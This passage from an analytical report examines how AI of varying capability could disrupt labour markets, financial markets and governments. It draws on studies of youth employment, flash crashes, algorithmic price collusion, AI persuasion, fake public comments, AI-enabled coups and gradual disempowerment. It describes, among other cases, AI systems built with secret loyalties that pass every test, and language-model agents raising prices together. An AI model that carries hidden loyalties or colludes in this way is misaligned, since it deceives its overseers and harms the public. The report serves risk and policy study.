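But savings on a task do not automatically reach the final product. Demirer and colleagues blamed human bottlenecks for the small rise in software releases among programmers who adopted AI. Acemoglu's figure of 0.66% for the decade to 2034 is probably too low, but a figure many times larger would require those bottlenecks to ease. A low figure would not mean that jobs are safe, because if employers automate 4.6% of tasks and the economy gains less than 1%, the result is close to the so-so case.

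### The employment evidence of 2026

A weak system can hurt a particular trade quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. The first ChatGPT could not search the web or open a file, and it often made things up. But the change was quick because clients can stop commissioning freelancers without dismissing anybody. The same report cites a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine-learning programmers, and two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible effect on total employment.

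Among employees, job growth has lagged for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

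The 19% is the gap in employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. Employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups started with 100 jobs, the exposed group would end with 89 and the other with 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in jobs such as care and construction.

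Several details fit an AI explanation. The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use AI for assistance, employment is flat or rising. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these descriptive facts. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that an occupation requires, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), also reports that revising their data processing made the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring more sensitive to the choice of method.

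*Looking for the Ladder*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, instead attributes the pattern to the steep rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in some occupations. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, which counts against the think tank's explanation.

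Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Software developers and management consultants rank high for both exposure to AI and ease of working from home, while electricians and janitors rank low on both. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings across occupations. A study that measures only exposure to AI may therefore pick up the effect of remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and train, and so less attractive to hire.

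Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires in an occupation with well above average exposure, relative to one well below average. When both are estimated together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero. Firms and regions that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors. Compared with carpenters, about one in twenty new hires of financial analysts has shifted from junior to senior.

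The two teams disagree about whether remote work explains the whole pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap remains after controlling for remote work, and argue that remote work does not predict both the age pattern and the concentration in automated occupations. The age pattern alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because Lambert and Schindler's explanation also predicts it, since beginners need the most supervision. But remote work can't easily explain the difference between automating and assisting uses of AI. Lambert and Schindler's data also stop in 2025, and they measure the junior share of hiring, which can fall while the number of juniors stays the same. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to rule out large effects of AI.

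If employers were turning away large numbers of young graduates, one might expect graduate unemployment to rise. WXXI News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) puts unemployment in June 2026 at 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the main American household survey for June, July and August 2026 and found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either. Some of Fairlie and Wu's estimates linked higher unemployment to occupations that allow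 remote work.

These results are compatible with a 19% gap. If a graduate can't find work as a junior programmer and takes a job in a hospital office instead, employment in the exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The survey also includes far fewer recent graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate rise in unemployment. The evidence rules out mass unemployment among graduates by the summer of 2026. It is consistent with AI closing off some entry-level jobs, but remote work may be responsible for much of the loss.

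A lasting fall in junior hiring would also hurt institutions that rely on human supervision. The officers who check an AI clerk's drafts learned the rules by deciding simple claims. If the clerk handles all the simple claims, in ten years the ministry will have fewer people who can spot a bad draft, and it will need a more capable clerk to get the same results.

### Simple programs in fast markets

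Programs with almost no ability can do large damage to financial markets in minutes. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and then recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described the crash that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program kept sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

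High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them quickly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. These trades all counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few real buyers were left. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. Many individual shares were still falling sharply because traders and their systems had withdrawn. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of shortly before.

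Some dispute the regulators' account. The Chicago exchange pointed out that the company's orders were a small part of the day's trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with using a program to place large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. How much he contributed is still uncertain. But all of these accounts involve simple programs.

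A software fault at a single firm caused Knight Capital's trading failure on 1 August 2012, without any interaction between clever strategies. Knight was one of the largest traders of American shares. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old function, unused for years, and the new software reused the signal that activated it. When the market opened, the old function sent out orders repeatedly because it no longer tracked whether Knight had already bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became four million trades in 154 stocks. Engineers trying to fix the fault removed the new software from the seven correct servers, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million and survived only because other firms put in money, and a rival soon took it over.

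Neither Knight's program nor the one that sold the futures could learn or plan. They did harm because they had permission to trade large amounts at high speed, and no limit on price or quantity stopped them. A more capable program might have done better, since anyone who knows roughly what Accenture is worth would not sell its shares for a cent each, but more intelligence does not remove the problem. Many of the systems that withdrew from the market during the flash crash acted sensibly for their owners, and the crash got worse because so many withdrew at once.

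### When many traders make the same mistake

The danger from similar behaviour has a simple formula. Suppose there are *n* traders, that each one's net buying varies with standard deviation σ, and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ)

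If 1,000 traders act independently, their correlation ρ is zero and the average moves by 3% of one trader's standard deviation, because buyers and sellers nearly cancel out. If the correlation is 0.3, it moves by 55%. With a million traders, the independent figure falls to 0.1%, but the correlated one stays at 55%. Even a correlation of 0.05 gives 23% for 1,000 traders. The formula doesn't include the traders' ability, so a thousand copies of a modest model can move a market more than a thousand different experts.

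In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper gives only their own views. They first calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the number of things it can reach (its "blast radius"). Banks calculate expected losses on loans in much the same way. Nagaraj and Lee then consider many agents that share one underlying model.

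Suppose a trading agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of making an error that costs its owner $1 million. Across 1,000 firms, the expected loss is $100,000 a day. If the errors are independent, one firm has an error about every two weeks on average, and the others can absorb the loss. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them together, they lose $1 billion in one day about once every 40 years on average. The expected loss is the same in both cases, and a supervisor who examines one firm at a time would see no difference.

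Nagaraj and Lee add that agents that respond to one another can become correlated even without a shared fault, if they defer more to their peers when markets are under stress. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk and that firms must depend less on any single model. For irreversible harm, this conclusion rests partly on the assumption that review cannot intercept the harmful action, which is false where a bank can hold a payment for an hour. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they show how such a risk would behave but not how large it is.

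Real AI traders' decisions may even be less correlated than those of human traders. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a 2025 Federal Reserve paper by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated a classic laboratory experiment on herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and less on what others had done than human subjects do. They did herd when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice. But the experiment gave each model different private information, and copies of one model that all read the same news would have much less reason to differ.

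### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Programs can also harm a market without a crash, by learning to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Even so, their profits usually reached 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both prices then gradually rose again. Human cartels rely on the same kind of punishment to stay together. Adding sellers weakened the effect, but with four of them profits were still 56% of the way to the monopoly level.

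The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and few firms would put up with bad prices for that long. Language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The agents soon charged well above the competitive level, although their instructions were only to pursue long-run profit. Their written plans mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how far prices rose, so a shop owner could write a prompt that leads to inflated prices without intending to.

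Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied the same question in trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders are programs that have private information about an asset's value and learn how aggressively to trade on it. If they compete, their trades push the price towards that value. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that the programs often learn to hold back, which raises their profits and makes the price less informative. In quiet markets they do this by punishing rivals, as the pricing programs did. In noisy markets they hold back because they learn badly. When an aggressive trade loses money by chance, the program rates that strategy as poor and never tries it again. All the programs make the same mistake, so they all trade timidly. The paper calls this "artificial stupidity", and in noisy markets a program that learned better would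 do less harm.

Simulations with two or three sellers in an unchanging market can exaggerate all of this. The best evidence from outside the laboratory is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in their pricing. In towns with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, as one would expect if the software weakens competition. A ceiling on AI capability would therefore have to be very low to prevent this harm, well below what the AI clerk needs to read a letter. However, the damage is slow and limited to the markets concerned.

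### What limits the damage in markets

Regulators take these mechanisms seriously but have little data on them. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that widespread use of a few models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time under stress. It added that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, listed dependence on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks and poor models among the main vulnerabilities. Its October 2025 follow-up report found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI and lacked comparable data. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England,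 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for waiting to see what happens, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

None of these bodies has reported a market failure caused by modern AI, but prices have fallen several times on news about AI. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of about $590 billion in market value, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. The loss was more than a thousand times Knight's in dollars, yet the market worked normally. Investors changed their minds about what Nvidia was worth, and sellers found buyers at each price on the way down. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, Accenture's shares traded at one cent although nobody had concluded that they were worth so little. A price fall alone is evidence that people expect AI to matter, but it can disrupt the market if investors who borrowed heavily have to sell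 as prices drop. That risk is one reason the Bank of England warned later in 2025 about the high valuations of AI companies.

Markets also have defences that the flash crash helped to create. American exchanges now pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price leaves a set band, and halt the whole market if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. Exchanges used the market-wide halt four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Brokers must check orders against limits before they reach an exchange. Capital rules require banks and brokers to hold enough of their owners' money to absorb losses, so that a firm's mistake does not ruin its customers. Measures like these make it harder for a program to cause a market crash, without making the program less capable.

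These safeguards work less well against faults that many firms share. A rule on order limits was already in force when Knight failed, but Knight had not complied with it. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds that traders could no longer value because shares inside the funds had also stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and withdrew it within the week because investors apparently rushed to sell before a halt could begin. Capital protects the system less when the same error reaches every firm than when losses fall on a few firms at a time.

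Slow adoption may be limiting disruption more than any of these rules. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 75% already used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Most of the rest involved a person who could notice a fault. The survey also found that the three largest suppliers provided 44% of the outside models that firms named. If firms remove the people and keep the suppliers, a fault in one model will reach many firms before anyone has time to look at it.

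## How AI could weaken or capture a government

A government depends on voters to choose it, citizens to challenge it through courts and consultations, clerks and soldiers to carry out its orders, and workers to fund it through taxes. AI could persuade the voters, overwhelm the courts and consultations, replace staff who might refuse an order, or make the state less dependent on its citizens' work. These routes require very different levels of capability, so a capability limit that blocks one may not block another.

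### Persuading voters

By 2026 AI systems could be more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The more skilled human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

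| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | – | About 13 |

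The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it exactly matched the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The experiment's rules may also have slowed the human persuaders, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, both of which a real campaigner can do.

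The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

These effects mostly faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

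Real campaigns also struggle to change how people vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns did sometimes persuade people long before a general election, but the effect faded by election day. AI may do better than leaflets and phone calls. In a 2025 study by Hause Lin and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, conversations with AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, but by less than 4 in the 2024 American presidential race. That study also relied on survey answers, and its participants were paid to pay attention, unlike voters in a real campaign.

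A rough calculation shows what a campaign would need. If a candidate trails by *M* votes and a share *s* of the people who talk to the AI switch sides, each switch closes the gap by two votes, so the campaign needs

*M* / (2*s*)

conversations. With a gap of 10,000 votes and a 2% switching rate, that is 250,000 conversations, or about 58,000 hours of talk. Some 20,000 copies of a model could get through them in three hours. The hard part is finding 250,000 persuadable voters who will chat with a stranger about politics for a quarter of an hour, and a cleverer model doesn't solve that. The rival campaign can also rent the same model.

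AI can therefore already out-persuade experts, and the limit on the damage is access to an audience. The companies that run popular chatbots have that access, because hundreds of millions of people use the chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for. It would not need to send anyone a message, and because people return to the same chatbot, it could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

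### Flooding offices with text

Overwhelming a government office takes far less ability than persuading voters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, and that a 19-year-old student had sent 7.7 million using simple software and made-up names. Most of the other fake comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for.

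Officials can often spot copied public comments, but a language model can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for people on low incomes. GPT-2 is an early model that tends to become incoherent within a page. Its comments made up more than half of those the proposal received on the federal website, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

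A modest rise in paperwork can have a large effect on an office that is nearly full. In the simplest model of a queue, with cases arriving at random at an average rate λ and one desk deciding them at an average rate μ, the average time from arrival to decision is

*W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose a tribunal can decide 100 appeals a day. If 90 arrive each day, an appeal takes a tenth of a day on average. If 99 arrive, it takes a whole day, so 10% more appeals make the wait ten times as long. If 110 arrive, the backlog grows by ten every day. Some of the extra appeals may be valid ones from people who could not have written them without AI. The tribunal is then overloaded because more people are getting access to justice, and the remedy is to hire more judges.

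AI has begun to add to the work of courts. By late 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases in which a court had dealt with material that AI had invented, usually citations of judgments that do not exist. Someone has to look up each citation. Better models invent fewer of them, but they also make it easier to produce a long and plausible filing for a hopeless case.

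*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), argues more broadly that courts, universities and the press survive by adapting while keeping their legitimacy, and that this depends on transparency, cooperation and accountability between people. In their view, AI weakens all three when it takes over the work in which people acquire expertise and answer to one another. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think that in most instances the damage comes from AI working as intended, without misuse.

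Australia's "Robodebt" scheme fits this description, although its program was too simple to count as AI. From 2015 the government compared tax records with benefit payments. It estimated each person's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, and demanded repayment when the estimate did not match the payments. People with irregular work had to prove that they owed nothing. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019. The benefits office had removed the officers who used to check such cases, and nobody with the authority to stop the scheme would listen to complaints.

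Software has also made some public services better, so Robodebt is a poor basis for saying that AI and public institutions are incompatible. The British government's Consult tool uses a language model to sort responses to public consultations by theme. In 2025 it sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with results close to those of officials working by hand. Later that year it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. These are the government's own figures, and they measure agreement with officials rather than better policy. Still, people who wrote to the water review were more likely to have their points counted than if a small team had skimmed what it could. Consult differs from Robodebt in that experts checked its work before anyone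 acted on it.

A single AI program can flood a government office with comments and appeals, and it needs no special permission, because the law obliges public bodies to accept them from anyone. Any limit on AI ability strict enough to prevent this would also rule out useful office work. Offices can reduce the problem by checking identities, charging small fees or using AI to sort submissions, but identity checks and fees also keep out some of the people the offices exist to serve.

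### Replacing the people who can refuse

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and members got inside and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and the passive behaviour of soldiers and police.

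Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders of a state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company, or another senior person there, could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every test and later act on that person's behalf. A few people with exclusive access to the strongest models could use the models' superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to overwhelm everyone else. The report is about AI that is more capable than humans across the board, and the last of these dangers would clearly require it.

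A leader who wants obedient staff needs a much less capable AI. Suppose a minister orders the benefits office to stop payments to everyone on a list of opposition members. An AI clerk needs no extra skill to do this, since it already suspends payments every day. A human officer might ask for the legal basis, work slowly or call a journalist. Because the order is easy to carry out, the opposition's protection came from the number of people who had to take part.

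Plotters could make a coup much easier to keep secret by replacing some officials with AI, even without automating the whole state. Suppose that a plot needs fifty officials and that each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. If AI systems that would never expose it take over forty of the posts, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. In practice officials watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, finds that soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. This makes a few obedient units more dangerous, because others may join them if they take the broadcasting station and look likely to win. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

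Moderately able systems would be less useful in the army than in the civil service. Controlling a hostile city takes machines that can move through buildings, tell a crowd from an ambush and keep working under attack, and a coup would need thousands of them. But armies also depend on staff who pass on orders, assign vehicles and decide who may enter a base, and much of that is office work. If software passed on the orders, a general planning a coup would have fewer people to win over. Moderately able but obedient systems would probably still not be enough for a coup without some human soldiers. They could be enough to let a leader already in office ignore the courts or punish opponents, which would do much of the same damage more slowly.

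Human refusal is an unreliable protection, since many coups have succeeded with human soldiers and many officials have carried out terrible orders. AI systems could even refuse more reliably than people do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments use AI systems that obey the law rather than a particular person, that outside experts check those systems for hidden loyalties, and that states buy from several suppliers so that no single supplier controls every post. But to refuse an unlawful order, an AI clerk has to recognise that it is unlawful, which may take more legal understanding than processing claims does. Limiting the ability of AI systems could therefore make this danger worse, by filling the state with systems that can carry out orders but cannot recognise which ones they should refuse.

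To capture a government with AI, a leader would need enough copies of a system to replace staff in every post where a refusal would matter. The copies would have the same permissions as the staff they replaced, and the leader may also be the person who grants those permissions.

### Gradual disempowerment

A state could also stop serving its citizens without anyone planning it. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people keep their influence over the economy, culture and the state partly because these systems need them, and that AI could slowly remove that need.

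The argument is that as AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more jobs, firms that keep human staff lose to those that don't, and a growing share of income goes to the owners of machines. Governments then collect less of their tax from wages and more from those owners. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. A government that collects its money from a few AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue. Citizens also lose the leverage that strikes give them, because nobody needs them to return to work.

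Meanwhile the state uses more AI because software makes decisions faster and more cheaply. Laws and procedures become too complicated for people to follow without help from the same systems. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which can make each further shift towards AI seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues stress that when people lose influence in one area, losses in the others become harder to resist, as companies with economic power pay for favourable laws and stories. They conclude that the loss could become irreversible. This could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted, because each owner may be responding sensibly to competition.

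Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, disagrees with much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but says that humans will still own the capital and so receive the income. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, states could tax it. Human buyers would also still shape culture through what they buy. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control against their will if their AI systems are honest with them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

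This is a strong objection to the claim that *humanity* would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to the citizens of a democracy. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and that states which no longer need their citizens' labour may neglect them. If a few hundred owners and officials end up governing everyone else, they have captured the state, whether or not they still control their AI systems.

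Other critics ask why people would let it happen. A commenter under the post *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of serving AI. More generally, Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict and been changed by it. Davidson adds that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond.

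These critics are probably right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but citizens have to respond while they still have something to bargain with. Strikes and tax revolts work best when the state needs workers, and an election matters only if officials will carry out the result. Norway is some evidence that a state can rely partly on oil revenue and still answer to its voters. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

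The disagreement also depends on how well people with good advice can cooperate. One co-author, commenting under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, gives the example of neighbouring states in an arms race. Each could have an AI diplomat that faithfully represents it, and the diplomats might still fail to agree, because the cleverer ones could try to commit themselves first and the weaker ones could fear any deal they don't fully understand. The co-author is uncertain and says the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Davidson expects cooperation to be fairly easy because there are few leading states and companies, but nobody has good evidence either way.

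AI systems would have to be very capable and have copies running throughout the economy to replace most human work. Replacing only part of that work would take less capability and fewer copies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies dangers by the kind of system behind them, lists the competence involved in a gradual loss of control as "variable". AI systems get their permissions one contract at a time, and each permission may be lawful and reasonable.

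### Whether a single threshold fits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that his concern about risks to civilisation begins with "powerful AI". He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every interface available to a person working online, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear if one appeared in about 2027. His answers include the AIs pursuing their own aims, a dictator or company using them to seize power, and economic disruption even if they trade peacefully.

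A threshold like this makes sense for an AI system that takes over by itself, or for a small group that overpowers a state with better weapons and strategy. Both need abilities that no person or ordinary organisation has. The threshold is far too high for the other routes. A student with simple software flooded a federal regulator with comments in 2017, and the models that beat the debaters fell well short of Amodei's definition. An obedient AI clerk is dangerous once it can do the clerk's job. Amodei is writing about threats to civilisation, so he does not need to cover a rigged consultation, but a ministry that used his threshold as its limit on AI capability would miss most of the ways AI could weaken its government.

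Only part of Amodei's definition is about intelligence. The rest concerns numbers, speed and access, which a system can have without being highly intelligent. A mediocre model installed in every office of a state, with authority to pay, refuse and suspend, would have millions of copies and all the interfaces it needs, while a Nobel-level model that a few researchers consult on an isolated computer would have neither. For persuasion and overload, one can at least test how well a system argues, or count how many fake comments an office can absorb, and then set a limit. For the replacement of staff and the state's slowly declining dependence on citizens, it is more useful to measure how many posts AI holds, who can change its instructions, and whether an office could still function if it switched the AI off.

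Some political disruption may not depend on how capable the AI is. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. A government that expects its rival to win everything with AI might suspend an election or seize a company, and it could do so even if existing systems still couldn't process payslips reliably.

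Limiting an AI system's abilities also does not limit how much work a ministry delegates to it. A ministry could adopt an AI clerk that passes every safety test for hacking and persuasion, and then not replace its human officers as they retire over ten years. By then nobody else would know how to pay benefits, and whoever controlled the clerk's instructions would control the income of everyone who relied on those payments. This could happen even if the clerk never became more capable.

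## Whether useful skills can be separated from dangerous ones

Most ministries that wanted an AI clerk would rent a general model and give it instructions and an account, rather than build one from scratch. The supplier also sells that model to programmers, chemists and banks. The clerk therefore has whatever skills the model has, including ones that are useless for deciding claims, such as breaking into payment systems.

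Mateusz's spiked profiles assume that a developer can raise one ability without raising another. If performance on every task instead depends on a single ability, and deciding the hardest claims requires more of it than a break-in does, then any model that can decide those claims can also break in. The width of the capability window therefore depends partly on how far abilities can be raised separately.

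### One ability or many

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. (Epoch's notes on its method swap the last two figures, but the gap is small either way.) A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark in a different category as to its rank on another in the same category.

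Principal component analysis measures how well a few numbers can stand in for a whole table of scores. Each component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The first component has the weights that capture as much as possible of the variance, which is the spread between models. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If *k* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

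(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If *k* benchmarks are unrelated, the first principal component explains only 1/*k* of the variance in their scores. With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, it explains 75%, so one number per model would contain most of the information in the 17 scores.

The share depends on the models and tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half for a larger but less complete set of scores. The second component is much smaller and hard to distinguish from noise. Models score high on it when they are good at using computers and tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, but this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

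*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks how the common factor changed over time, using scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though many of the scores are missing. Four of the tests, on general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, give the longest comparison.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component's share |
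|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
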